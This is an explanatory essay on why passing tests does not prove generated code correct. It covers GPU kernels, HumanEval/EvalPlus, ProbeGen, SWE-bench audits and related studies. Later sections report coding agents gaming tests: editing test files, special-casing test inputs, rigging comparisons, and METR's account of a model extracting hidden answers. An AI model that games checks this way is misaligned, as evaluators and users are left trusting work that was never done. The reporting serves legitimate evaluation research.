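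One of the bugs is in a kernel that should add up 64 numbers and pass the total to GELU, a function that returns almost zero for strongly negative numbers. The kernel's loop stops one step early, so it adds only 32 of them. On KernelBench's random inputs, the numbers are mostly between −0.4 and −0.1, so both the full and half totals are far below zero and GELU returns almost zero for both. The error would exceed the benchmark's tolerance of 0.01 only if the half total rose above about −2.7. In a simulation of 400,000 output values, the half total never rose above −3.7 and the largest error was 0.0005, so the kernel passes despite ignoring half its data.

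These results do not disprove the claim that random tests catch most defects. Kernels that passed a test can contain only the defects that the test missed, and the study does not count the faulty kernels that the test caught. If KernelBench had rejected 6,000 other faulty kernels, the claim would be true, but 8.6% of the accepted kernels would still be wrong.

### Inputs that users and attackers choose

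The GELU bug also shows that d depends on both the program and how the tester draws inputs. The same kernel is badly wrong on inputs that are positive enough, so a user with that kind of data would see errors all the time.

Suppose a program takes a 64-bit whole number and is wrong on every number below a million. If a tester draws a billion inputs uniformly from all 2^64, the chance that at least one is below a million is about 1 in 18,000. The tester could truthfully report that d is tiny, but most people use small numbers, so they would constantly get wrong answers. The guarantee carries over to users only if their inputs resemble the test inputs. For example, if no input is more than ten times as likely in use as in testing, users see a failure rate of at most 10d. For a newly written program, usually nobody knows this factor.

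Changing the distribution of test inputs can expose bugs that more tests of the same kind would never find. *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* points out that kernels with faulty assumptions about block sizes can pass at the benchmark's fixed shape and fail at others. The researchers built 24 kernels, nine with planted errors, and compared their outputs with a more precise reference across a range of shapes. The tests caught all nine faulty kernels and passed all 15 correct ones. This is encouraging, but the researchers chose the errors themselves, and 24 kernels is a small sample.

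*A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) applied broader tests to a public collection of kernels that their source system had already accepted. It judged 39.5% of them broken in a way that no tolerance for rounding would allow. Its tests cover some kinds of fault that DIRIGO does not check for, such as failure at another shape or different answers on different runs. Biberstein and colleagues keep the shapes fixed and treat the computer's rounded numbers as exact. The two percentages therefore measure different things, and the gap between them is weak evidence of which study is stricter on ordinary wrong answers.

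An attacker who knows the one input in 2^64 that triggers a backdoor can trigger it every time, because attackers don't have to choose inputs at random. A code generator trained to score well on a benchmark can cause a similar problem by writing programs that exploit the tests. *LARK* (2026) reports that some kernels passed KernelBench's checks and showed fake speedups of 50 to 120 times by exploiting the benchmark's own code.

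The "Bananas" program described earlier is an extreme case. The hash function guarding its branch, SHA-3-256, has 2^256 possible values, so a billion random tests would have less than a 1 in 10^68 chance of triggering the branch. Miceli Barone and colleagues explain that even someone who has the code has no practical way to find an input that triggers it.

A reader of the code may be unable to tell whether a diverging input exists. Suppose the program accepts only 20-byte inputs and diverges from the normal program when the input's hash matches a stored 256-bit value. If its author produced that value by hashing a secret input, the two programs are not equivalent. If the author chose the value at random, almost certainly no 20-byte input matches it and the programs are equivalent. The code looks the same in both cases. A cautious reviewer can sensibly reject any program that has such a branch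 for no stated reason, but can't reject every program that compares a hash with a stored value, because ordinary login checks do this too.

### What a test generator can produce

People who test compilers usually write a test generator, which turns random bits into programs to use as test inputs. An input the generator can never produce contributes nothing to d, so a compiler could be wrong on all such inputs and still pass every test.

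Yu, Tan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Complexity Theory of Randomised Testing* that a test generator can cover a set of inputs if and only if the set is semi-decidable, meaning that an algorithm can always confirm that a member belongs to it. To cover a set, the generator must produce only members of the set and give each one a nonzero chance of appearing.

The proof first shows that if a test generator covers a set, an algorithm can confirm that x is a member by trying every finite string of random bits until one makes the generator produce x. Conversely, if an algorithm can confirm members, a test generator can use dovetailing to find one member and keep it in reserve. It then picks a random candidate and a random time limit, and outputs the candidate if the algorithm confirms it in time. Otherwise it outputs the reserved member.

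A test generator can therefore cover all programs that halt, but none can cover all programs that run forever, so random testing cannot fully test a requirement such as "the compiler must not crash on a program that never halts". A tester can generate many endless loops of familiar kinds, but that tests a weaker requirement, and Yu and colleagues recommend making the trade-off explicit. Combining their result with Rice's theorem, they show that no non-trivial semantic property can have both a generator that covers every program with the property and one that covers every program without it. The set of equivalent program pairs is not semi-decidable, so no generator can cover every pair an equivalence checker should accept.

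A test generator also has to be fast. Yu and colleagues call one efficient if its running time grows only polynomially with the length of its output, and they find that inputs can be hard to recognise but easy to generate. For example, it is hard to decide whether a logical formula has a solution, but a test generator can choose a solution first and then build a formula around it, with each part satisfied by that solution. This method can produce every formula that has a solution. Whoever wrote the "Bananas" program did much the same by choosing the secret input before computing its hash. Yu and colleagues prove that every efficient test generator uses some version of this method.

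Other inputs are easy to recognise but hard to generate. Anyone can compute the hashes of two different strings and check whether they match, but an efficient way to produce matching pairs would break the hash function. If secure hash functions exist, no efficient test generator can produce such pairs.

Differential testing of compilers has a similar limit. Testers need programs that halt, preferably each with a known limit on its number of steps, so that they don't have to guess how long to wait. A test generator can cover all such combinations of program, input and step limit, but under standard assumptions no efficient one can, even with a perfect solver for logical formulas. Feedback from earlier runs does not remove this limit. Coverage-guided fuzzing, which alters earlier inputs to reach new parts of the code, also cannot cover every combination if its memory grows only polynomially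 with program size. In practice, compiler testers have to cover only some of the combinations or use arbitrary time limits.

These impossibility results hold for every distribution the tester might choose. The possibility results guarantee only that each input has a probability above zero, so they are weaker than they may sound. A test generator that produces an input with probability 10^−80 covers that input, but no tester will ever see it.

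### Where a few random tests come close to proof

Some programs, if they give a wrong answer on one input, give wrong answers on almost all inputs. The standard example is a program that computes a polynomial, an expression built from variables and constants by addition, subtraction and multiplication.

Two different polynomials in one variable, each of degree at most k, have the same value at no more than k points, because their difference is a nonzero polynomial of degree at most k. If the tester picks a random point from a finite field with p elements, such as the whole numbers modulo a prime p, the two polynomials have the same value there with probability at most k/p. The Schwartz–Zippel lemma gives the same limit for polynomials in many variables, where k is the largest total degree of any term.

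For example, (x + 1)^2 and x^2 + 1 differ by 2x. Modulo 101 they agree only at x = 0, so one random test exposes the difference with probability 100/101. With polynomials of degree 10 and a prime near 2^61, one test misses a difference with probability at most about 4 in 10^18, and three independent tests all miss it with probability below 1 in 10^51. The formula (1 − d)^m still applies, but d must now be either zero or at least 1 − k/p, whereas for an ordinary program it could be anything. A tester has to know beforehand that both programs compute polynomials and how large the degree can be. Passed tests alone cannot establish this, so somebody usually has to look at the code.

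*Mirage* (Wu, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to tensor programs, which compute with large arrays of numbers. It searches automatically for faster versions of a program and has to check that each one still computes the same thing. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that random tests offer hardly any guarantee for programs in general, so they restrict the check to a class they call LAX, which includes multi-linear operations such as matrix multiplication and convolution, as well as division and a limited use of exponentiation. Division can be checked using multiplication, because a/b equals c/e exactly when ae equals bc, provided b and e are not zero. They prove that random tests over finite fields work for the whole class, and that more tests can make the chance of a wrong approval as small as the user likes.

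Mirage splits a larger program into parts that belong to LAX and checks each optimised part against the original. The faulty GELU kernel would not qualify because it takes minimums, which can hide a difference on nearly every input. The check also uses exact arithmetic in a finite field, so it does not test for the rounding errors that appear when the program runs on a graphics processor.

Some of the same programs can be checked without relying on random tests. *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* (Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) presents Volta, a tool that can verify matrix multiplications, convolutions and several forms of attention, including kernels written by language models. The paper proves that Volta never approves a pair of kernels that are not equivalent. For a well-defined class of kernels, Volta also approves every equivalent pair.

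## Short functions that pass their unit tests

Most programs that people request from a code generator are not polynomials, so passing a few tests falls far short of proving them correct. Yet the best-known benchmarks for code generators judge each program by a few tests. HumanEval, which OpenAI introduced in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), consists of 164 short, handwritten Python problems. The model receives a function's name, arguments and description, and writes the body. The evaluator then runs the function on hidden inputs and compares the outputs with the expected ones. Programmers call such checks of one small piece of code unit tests. HumanEval has fewer than ten per problem on average, and a function counts as correct only if it passes all of them.

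The usual score is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k programs sampled for a problem passes every test. To estimate it, the evaluator samples n programs (200 in the 2021 paper), counts the c programs that pass, and computes

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k programs out of n. The fraction is the chance that k programs drawn from the n all fail. The benchmark score is the average over all problems. If three of ten programs pass, pass@1 is 30% and pass@5 is about 92%. The higher figure matters only to someone who can tell which of the five programs is right. The evaluator has the hidden tests for that, but a user usually has nothing similar.

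### More tests for the same problems

A program can pass its unit tests by luck. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a function that should return the distinct elements common to two lists, in sorted order. ChatGPT's version sorted the elements but then converted them to a set, and Python does not guarantee the order of a set. In the HumanEval inputs that the paper shows, the only common elements are 2, 3 and 4. The standard version of Python places a small whole number in a small set according to its remainder after division by 8, so these three happen to come out sorted. When the common elements are 1, 6 and 8, the 8 comes out first because its remainder is 0.

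Liu and colleagues built a tool called EvalPlus to find such inputs. ChatGPT read each problem's reference solution and wrote initial inputs. The tool then made many small changes to them, such as adding 1 to a number or removing an item from a list, and used the reference solution to get the expected outputs. The researchers also wrote conditions, such as n > 0, to exclude inputs the function was not meant to handle. The average number of tests per problem rose from 9.6 to 764.

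The extended benchmark, HumanEval+, lowered the pass@k scores of 26 models by up to 19.3–28.9%, depending on k. Two open models that had scored no better than ChatGPT on the old tests beat it on HumanEval+. Some of HumanEval's own reference solutions were wrong. A reduced version with about 16 well-chosen tests per problem worked nearly as well as the full set, so the choice of tests seems to matter more than their number.

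EvalPlus did the same for MBPP, a Google collection of 974 simple Python tasks with three tests each. According to *Improving LLM Code Generation via Requirement-Aware Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the extended version adds an average of 104 tests per task and corrects ambiguous descriptions. Correcting the descriptions can matter as much as adding tests, because a task with an unclear description doesn't measure a model fairly, however many tests it has.

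Researchers still used these benchmarks in 2026. For example, *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) compares prompt styles on HumanEval+. But *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) acknowledges that the original HumanEval and MBPP are fairly easy by 2025 standards. Models may also have seen these old problems in training. LiveCodeBench adds new problems over time to address this, as *Enhancing the Code Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Consistency-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. New problems make memorised answers less likely, but they still need good tests.

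### Searching for a diverging input

People write fixed sets of tests without seeing the programs they will be used to check. Allamanis and Yin (2025), in *Disproving Program Equivalence with LLMs*, instead had a language model read each program and look for inputs that might expose a fault. Their method, ProbeGen, gives the model both the generated program and the reference program. The model writes Python code that generates inputs, and ProbeGen runs both programs on them. If the outputs match, ProbeGen shows them to the model, which tries again.

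As in all differential testing, the model doesn't have to predict the right output, which avoids the wrong expected outputs that were common in the *Nexus* exercise. The model can also be wrong about the code without producing false evidence, because the test compares only the two programs' outputs.

One task shows how this works. A character stands in the top left cell of a grid and has to follow a list of directions, walking one or more steps for each. The function must determine whether the character can reach the bottom right cell without falling into a hole. One generated program passed the unit tests even though it also allowed zero steps. On the second attempt, the model proposed this grid, where 1 marks a hole, with the directions right, down, down, right:

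```
0 0 1
0 1 0
0 0 0
```

One step to the right puts the character directly above the central hole, and two steps put it in the corner hole, so there is no valid path and the reference program returned False. The generated program took zero steps to the right, went down the left side and along the bottom, and returned True. The model had tried this grid for a reason unrelated to zero steps, having wrongly suggested that the important difference was how the two programs explored the grid.

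Allamanis and Yin tested the method on LBPP, a fairly new benchmark of Python problems that they thought was unlikely to have leaked into training data. They collected about 10,000 programs from various models and used Gemini Flash 2.0, a small and cheap model, to search for differences. It made at most 21 calls per program: three first attempts, two follow-ups to each, and then two more rounds with one follow-up to each of those six. In a separate comparison of search strategies, more rounds with feedback generally helped more than additional independent attempts.

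ProbeGen could run 89% of the programs. For those, the results were:

| | ProbeGen reported no important difference | ProbeGen reported an important difference |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the unit tests | 33.6% | 10.8% |
| Failed the unit tests | 5.9% | 49.7% |

Of the 44.4% of programs that passed the unit tests, ProbeGen reported that about a quarter (24.3%) differed from the reference program in an important way. The unit tests also caught faults that ProbeGen missed, rejecting about 15% of the programs in which it had reported no important difference. Allamanis and Yin recommend running the unit tests first, which take little compute, and using ProbeGen only on programs that pass. Some of the 33.6% that passed both checks may still be wrong.

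### When a difference is not an error

The word "important" in the table is hard to apply. As with the two Fibonacci functions, an input on which the programs diverge shows that the generated program is wrong only if the specification defines what should happen on that input. Allamanis and Yin call the other cases spurious counterexamples. Some come from inputs that make no sense for the task, such as a negative number of students. On such an input, one program may raise an error and another return a meaningless number, and the description usually gives no reason to prefer either.

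In other cases the input is reasonable but the task allows more than one output. Suppose the task is to return the positions of all items in a list that have some property. One program returns [3, 4] and another returns [4, 3]. If the description doesn't mention order, both are right. In the HumanEval problem about common elements, the description required sorted output, so a difference in order was an error.

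ProbeGen uses a second prompt to Gemini Flash 2.0 to filter out differences that don't matter, based on the task description, the input and the two outputs. Without this filter, about 43% of the programs that passed the unit tests would have counted as different from the reference, rather than 24.3%.

Spurious differences were an even bigger problem with random testing. The researchers ran Hypothesis, a Python tool that generates random inputs, for up to three minutes of processor time per program. It found a difference in 72% of the programs that it could test and that had passed the unit tests. The inputs had to have the right types but did not have to make sense for the task, and many of the differences were spurious.

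Some cases are difficult for people too. One task asks for a function that counts how often a string occurs in a text, ignoring case and allowing overlaps. After three rounds of ordinary inputs, the model tried searching for the Greek string ΣΣ in ΣΣΣΣ. The reference program returned 3 and the generated program returned 1. Greek has two lower-case forms of sigma, ς at the end of a word and σ elsewhere. The generated program converted the text to lower case as σσσς and the search string as σς, so it found only one match.

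Allamanis and Yin call this case contentious because the difference might be irrelevant in a student exercise but important in software for users in many countries. I don't think ambiguity excuses the generated program, because ΣΣ occurs three times in ΣΣΣΣ before any conversion to lower case. A better excuse is that nobody expected Greek text, but the description doesn't exclude it.

To measure the filter's mistakes, the two researchers judged up to two reported differences per problem themselves, using the same information as the filter. They found that 77.1% of the differences the filter kept were real errors. Multiplying 24.3% by 0.771 gives their corrected estimate that 18.7% of the programs that passed the unit tests were wrong in some way that matters.

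That correction removes false alarms but does not account for real errors that the filter dismissed or the search never found, so the true share among these programs could be higher. The share is a poor guide to ordinary use, however, because the models were prompted to write as, for example, a "careless" data engineer or a "tired" teacher in order to produce a wide variety of mistakes. Programs from a current model with a sensible prompt may well contain fewer hidden errors.

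### Comparing programs without a reference

ProbeGen requires a reference program, and someone who already has one rarely needs a code generator to write another. An evaluator without one can sample several programs for the same task and compare them, as functional clustering does. Allamanis and Yin tried this. They used ProbeGen to group programs that behaved alike, then chose from the largest group. Pass@1 rose only from 40.6% to 44.6%, and it did not rise at all without the filter.

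*Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Valentin, Madadi et al., 2026) uses disagreement between sampled programs to estimate how often a model is wrong. For a given task, let E be the probability that a randomly sampled program gives the wrong output on a randomly chosen input. Let I, the incoherence, be the probability that two independently sampled programs give different outputs on the same random input. Unlike E, incoherence can be measured without a reference program.

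If two programs give different outputs where only one output is right, at least one of the programs is wrong. The probability that they differ is therefore no greater than the probability that the first is wrong plus the probability that the second is wrong. Each of those probabilities is E, so

I ≤ 2E, and therefore E ≥ I/2.

If two programs disagree 20% of the time, for example, the model must be wrong at least 10% of the time on that task.

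Valentin and colleagues say that the method never gives a false alarm, because programs from a model that is always right all return the same output for the same input. This depends on their assumption that every input has exactly one right output. If a task leaves the order of a list open, one program can return [3, 4] and another [4, 3] without either being wrong. The method then needs a filter like ProbeGen's, with the same risk of mistakes.

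One study tested 16 models on HumanEval and a hand-checked version of MBPP with 426 tasks, looking for disagreements between programs written for the same task. For each task, the study sampled ten programs and generated 1,000 inputs by altering the benchmark's own. It then used the reference solutions to find errors that the comparison had missed. Among the tasks where the programs made any errors, they disagreed on 69% in MBPP and 66% in HumanEval. A disagreement shows that at least one of the ten programs is wrong, but not which one.

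Sampling more programs raised the detection rate more than trying more inputs did. With GPT-4o on MBPP, the rate rose from 40% with two programs to 72% with ten and 81% with 50, while the cost of the model calls rose from about $2 to $9 and then $44. Going from 100 inputs to 10,000 raised the detection rate only from 68% to 74%. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's choices more random, also helped by making the programs more varied.

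Sharma and David (2025), in *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation*, used symbolic execution to search for disagreements between sampled programs. Symbolic execution represents inputs as unknowns and works out which conditions lead to which outputs. If the tool found no difference between two programs within ten seconds, they treated the programs as equivalent. Their system gave no answer when the sampled programs differed too much. They report that it accepted bad programs only 0.01% of the time, but this cannot be right as a percentage, because a single mistake among the 831 problems in their benchmark would be 0.12%. Their other figures suggest a rate nearer 1%, which would still be low.

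### Mistakes that every sample shares

No search for disagreements can reveal a mistake that all the programs share. Suppose that on every input 95% of the programs give the right output and 5% give the same wrong one. Two programs then disagree with probability 2 × 0.95 × 0.05, or 9.5%. The probability is the same if 95% give the same wrong output and 5% give the right one. In both cases the bound shows only that E is at least 4.75%, although the model is wrong 5% of the time in the first case and 95% in the second. If every program gives the same wrong output, I is zero and the bound shows only that E is at least zero.

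On MBPP tasks where the ten programs showed no disagreement in the experiments, an average of 19% of outputs differed from the reference solution's, compared with 30% over all MBPP tasks. On HumanEval, the figures were 5% and 11%. Some of these differences may come from faults in the benchmark rather than in the programs. If a task description is unclear, all ten programs may follow one reasonable interpretation and the reference solution another.

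The extended version of the paper, *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2025), gives separate results for each model. These are four of them on HumanEval, with the lower bound calculated as half the incoherence:

| Model | Measured error | Incoherence | Lower bound on error | Faulty tasks detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 21.4% | 19.5% | 9.8% | 92% |
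| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.6% | 3.0% | 1.5% | 72% |
| Claude 4 Opus | 6.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 30% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 6.1% | 0.8% | 0.4% | 28% |

The method worked best on the weakest model, whose mistakes varied from one program to the next. The two Claude models made far fewer errors but repeated them much more consistently, so disagreement between programs revealed less than a third of the tasks with errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a similar error rate but a much higher detection rate, so model strength alone doesn't explain the difference. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones might behave differently.

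Valentin and colleagues found that ranking the 16 models by disagreement gave almost the same order as ranking them by errors, with correlations of 0.92 and 0.94 on the two benchmarks. They suggest that disagreement could replace reference solutions when comparing models. That seems reasonable as long as nobody trains a model to do well on this measure, because a model that always returned the same wrong program would have zero disagreement and rank first.

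A reference program can share a mistake with the program under test. In the grid task, the model also tried a grid whose only hole was in the centre, with the same directions: right, down, down, right. The character can reach the goal by going along the top and down the right side, but it is then in the last column and cannot take the final step right. On a strict reading, the description requires the answer False, because no path follows all four directions. Both programs returned True, so ProbeGen recorded no difference. Perhaps the task's author meant to let the character stop early, but the description doesn't say so, and comparing the two programs could not reveal the question.

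## Patches judged by a project's own tests

Most programming work changes software that already exists. Someone files an issue, which reports a bug or requests a feature, and a developer writes a patch, a set of edits to the project's files. The developer submits the patch in a pull request, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it. Code generators now do this work as coding agents, and evaluators often judge their patches by tests that the project's developers wrote for a human patch.

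SWE-bench, which Jimenez and colleagues introduced in 2023, is the best-known benchmark that judges patches by a project's own tests. It has 2,294 tasks from 12 Python projects. *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026) explains that SWE-bench's makers collected merged pull requests that were linked to an issue and changed the project's tests. The makers then ran those tests to confirm that the tests failed before the human patch and passed after it.

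The model receives the issue text and the project as it was before the fix, but not the tests from the human pull request. After the model submits a patch, the evaluator adds those tests and runs two groups of tests. Tests in the first group fail on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed. Tests in the second group pass on the old code and should still pass if the patch has not broken the behaviour they check. The patch counts as correct only if every test in both groups passes.

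In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, with three engineers on each, and kept 500 that seemed fair. This smaller set, SWE-bench Verified, became a standard benchmark for new models.

A developer who adds tests to a pull request usually wants to check one patch and has no reason to rule out other patches. The tests are therefore only a partial specification. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Django, a web framework. The issue asked for a change in how Django passes a database password to another program, which has to receive it as text. The human patch converts the password to text first, so it also handles numbers, which the issue does not seem to have mentioned. The tests tried only the password "secret", which is already text. Twenty-five patches from coding agents left out the conversion and passed, although they would fail if the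 password were a number.

Deliberately damaging the human patch also shows how much the tests miss. *Probe to Generate* (2026) makes a small edit that changes the patch's behaviour and keeps the result if it still passes all the original tests. In one Django task, the tests check the output of `escape()` but never run `urlize()`, which processes web addresses and depends on `escape()`, so a patch that breaks `urlize()` passes.

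### Accepted patches that are wrong

Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, studied 877 accepted patches from three coding agents on SWE-bench Verified. They first ran all of each project's tests. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the human pull request changed, so an accepted patch can break something that another file checks. For example, one patch changed how Django encodes session data in an older format, and Django's decoder for that format could no longer read it. Of the 877 patches, 68 (7.8%) failed a test that the human patch passed. This lowered the agents' scores by 4.5 percentage points on average.

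They then built PatchDiff, a tool for differential testing of patches. It finds functions that the developers' tests call directly and that depend on the changed code. It then gives both patches to a small language model, GPT-4o mini, which writes tests that should pass with one patch and fail with the other. PatchDiff runs each test 20 times per patch to discard those whose results vary by chance. Like ProbeGen, it uses the human version as a reference program. It found a difference for 260 patches, or 29.6%.

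One of these patches came from a task in SymPy, a Python package for algebra. When automatic evaluation was switched off, creating a point with real coordinates raised an error that imaginary coordinates were not allowed. The agent's patch removed the error by skipping the check whenever evaluation was off, but SymPy then also accepted points with imaginary coordinates. The human patch corrected the check.

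The researchers examined 77 of the 260 patches by hand to find out which differences were errors. They judged 22 wrong and four right, and could not judge the other 51 because the issues lacked enough detail. In one of those cases, the issue required a saved figure from a plotting package to load again without an error. The figure loaded without its drawing surface under the agent's patch and with it under the human patch, and the issue did not specify either behaviour.

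Wang and colleagues estimate from this that 11% of accepted patches are wrong, counting only clear errors. If all 51 undecided patches were wrong too, the same calculation would give about 31%. Some of the patches for which PatchDiff found no difference may also be wrong. Half of the 22 clearly wrong patches passed every test the developers had written, so running the full test suite would catch only the other half.

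Later studies added tests to the benchmark. *UTBoost* (2025) used a language model to write them and found 36 tasks with insufficient tests. It reports that 92 of 584 (15.7%) accepted patches on SWE-bench Verified were wrong, as were 170 of 599 (28.4%) on a smaller selection called SWE-bench Lite. These percentages probably cover only patches for tasks whose tests UTBoost had improved. When Yu, Cao and colleagues applied UTBoost's tests to 11,041 accepted patches from 30 agents, only 105 (1%) failed.

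The paper's own method, SWE-ABS, rejected 2,184 of the same patches, or 19.8%. It has GPT-5 write tests from the issue, the human patch and the existing tests, especially for affected lines of code that no test reaches. GPT-5 then writes faulty versions of the human patch that pass the existing tests, and adds tests that reject them. Reaching more lines only raised the number of tasks on which the new tests rejected a patch from 190 to 198. Adding the tests based on faulty versions raised it to 251 of the 500. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place.

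GPT-5 sees the human patch, so it may write tests that only that patch can pass. The researchers checked all 500 tasks by hand, found such tests in 53 and corrected them. Even without counting any rejections on those 53 tasks, the tests reject 1,683 patches, or 15%. The researchers decided for themselves which tests were fair, so some of these patches might be of the kind that Wang and colleagues could not judge either way.

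The two studies used different agents and different standards of proof, which could easily explain the gap between 11% and 20%. Both rates are well above the few percent at which a two-point difference between agents would be meaningful. An older manual check, *SWE-Bench+* (2024), found a roughly similar rate. Among the patches from a GPT-4 agent that SWE-bench Verified had accepted, 12.5% were incorrect and 9.8% were incomplete. Removing these and other patches that seemed suspicious for different reasons lowered the agent's score from 22.4% to 10%. The paper focuses mainly on issues that give away the solution.

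Harder tasks do not necessarily have better tests. SWE-bench Pro is a newer benchmark with longer tasks in several programming languages. On 150 of its tasks, the stronger tests lowered agents' scores by 16.5 points on average, compared with 14.6 on SWE-bench Verified.

### Correct patches that fail

Tests written for one patch can also check for details that only that patch has. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported an audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified problems. OpenAI chose problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any fault they reported.

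The audit found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required specific implementation details. One task was to make pylint, a tool that checks Python code, include type information in its diagrams. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the human patch introduced but the issue doesn't mention. A patch that solves the problem without a function of that name fails at the import, before any test runs.

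In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the issue did not ask for. For example, a SymPy pull request had fixed three faults in one function, but the task description covers only one of them. Models often fixed that one and failed the tests for the other two. The remaining 5.1% had assorted problems. OpenAI summarises the whole 59.4% as having tests that reject correct solutions, though its detailed account also includes faults in the problem descriptions.

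The 59.4% figure can't be applied to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI picked problems that a strong model had trouble with, and unfair tests are one cause of that trouble. The 82 or so faulty problems are about 16% of the 500. If models could solve all the other problems and none of these, the highest possible score would be about 84%. The best reported score at the time was 80.9%, which would leave almost no room to measure improvement.

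Some models did solve faulty problems, apparently because they had memorized the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue does not clearly specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning referred to Django adding such a parameter around version 4.1. For some tasks, every model OpenAI examined could reproduce the human patch or specific details of the problem text. A pass on an unfair test may therefore be evidence that the model was trained on the human patch.

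OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro. It withdrew that advice in July 2026 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit of all 731 public SWE-bench Pro tasks. An automatic filter used the instructions, the tests and models' attempts to flag 286 tasks for closer review. Coding agents investigated each flagged task several times, and a researcher who read their findings judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the 731). Five engineers separately reviewed each flagged task, and their review found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

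"Broken" includes tests that are too weak as well as tests that are too strict. Weak tests were the main problem in 4.1% of all tasks according to the agents' review and in 9.4% according to the engineers. Both figures seem low compared with the 16.5-point drop that SWE-ABS caused on its 150 tasks. The filter may explain the difference, because it relied partly on records of failed attempts, and a task that every model passes with a faulty patch has no failures to investigate.

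Scores on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If the agents' review is right, 23.3% of the tasks were broken for reasons other than weak tests, which leaves 76.7% without such faults. A model that scored 80.3% must therefore have passed at least a few tasks that were too strict, too vague or misleading. It could have done so by guessing well, following the project's conventions or remembering the human patch, and the score does not show which.

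*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit posted on the forum LessWrong, gives a lower estimate. It reports that 15–24% of all the tasks are unsolvable because they are ambiguous or their tests are too narrow. It doesn't count tasks whose only fault is weak tests, so the gap between the two estimates is smaller than it appears.

SWE-bench Pro is still used as a source of tasks. *SWEPatchTest* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses 342 of them, chosen after a language model and human reviewers removed tasks with weak or overly specific tests. The researchers also removed tasks that were too easy for their purpose, so the 389 excluded tasks are not a count of faulty ones.

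### Code written only to pass

The agents in these studies did not see the tests, but working programmers usually do, and so do coding agents asked to make the tests pass. An agent that can read the tests can often easily write an incorrect program that passes them all.

It is hard to measure how often this happens, because a program that passes by a shortcut looks successful. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) avoided this problem by making the tests contradict the specification, so that no program that follows the specification can pass. They had a language model alter tests from SWE-bench Verified and LiveCodeBench in two ways. In the "one-off" version, one expected output is wrong. For example, if the specification implies that a function returns 4 for the input 2, the test requires 5. In the "conflicting" version, the tests require both 4 and 5 for that input.

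For SWE-bench, the researchers discarded altered tests that either the human patch or the unchanged code could pass, which left 349 tasks in each version. LiveCodeBench supplied another 103, which did not go through this check because LiveCodeBench has no standard solutions. The agents could read and change the test files. They had up to ten attempts and received a report of the failed tests after each. The researchers instructed them to follow the specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong.

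GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones. On the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks, which need only one function, it passed 2.9%. The result for conflicting tests is the stronger evidence, because an agent can hardly believe that the maintainers want two different answers to the same question. An agent that meets a single odd test in a large project might believe that they want that behaviour, even though its instructions put the specification first.

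Some agents edited the tests. Others wrote code that recognised a test and gave it a special answer, changed how the program compares values so that wrong answers counted as equal to right ones, or kept a hidden record so that the same request got different answers at different times. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited tests when the tests conflicted, while OpenAI's models used all four methods.

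On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, which are short problems, GPT-5 passed 92% with loose instructions and 1% with strict ones. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, stricter instructions only reduced its pass rate from 66% to 54%. Allowing the agent to give up and ask for a person reduced GPT-5's rate on those tasks from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less. These are 2025 models, and the rates for current ones could be very different.

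METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. It detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had run in the same setup. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment, or using methods the task forbids, to score better without solving the task as intended. In one task, the model used its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

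METR's estimate depended almost entirely on how it scored those attempts:

| Scoring of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure (METR's usual rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | over 270 hours | none given |

Scoring a cheat as a failure could understate what the model can do, since it might have been able to solve some of those tasks honestly. Scoring it as a success credits the model with work it did not do. Excluding the cheating attempts left METR with no results for several of the long tasks that matter most. METR had few long tasks to begin with, since only five of its 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*.

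METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. All three also depend on METR having found all the cheating, because any it missed was counted as ordinary success. METR concluded from other benchmark results and the general trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. OpenAI had the right to review the report before publication, and METR states that it did not change its conclusions as a result.

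### Hidden tests, new tests and human review

In ImpossibleBench, hiding the tests reduced passes on the impossible tasks almost to zero, but it also made the agents worse at the ordinary versions. Giving the agents read-only access to the tests restored most of that performance and stopped them from editing the tests, but not from taking other shortcuts.

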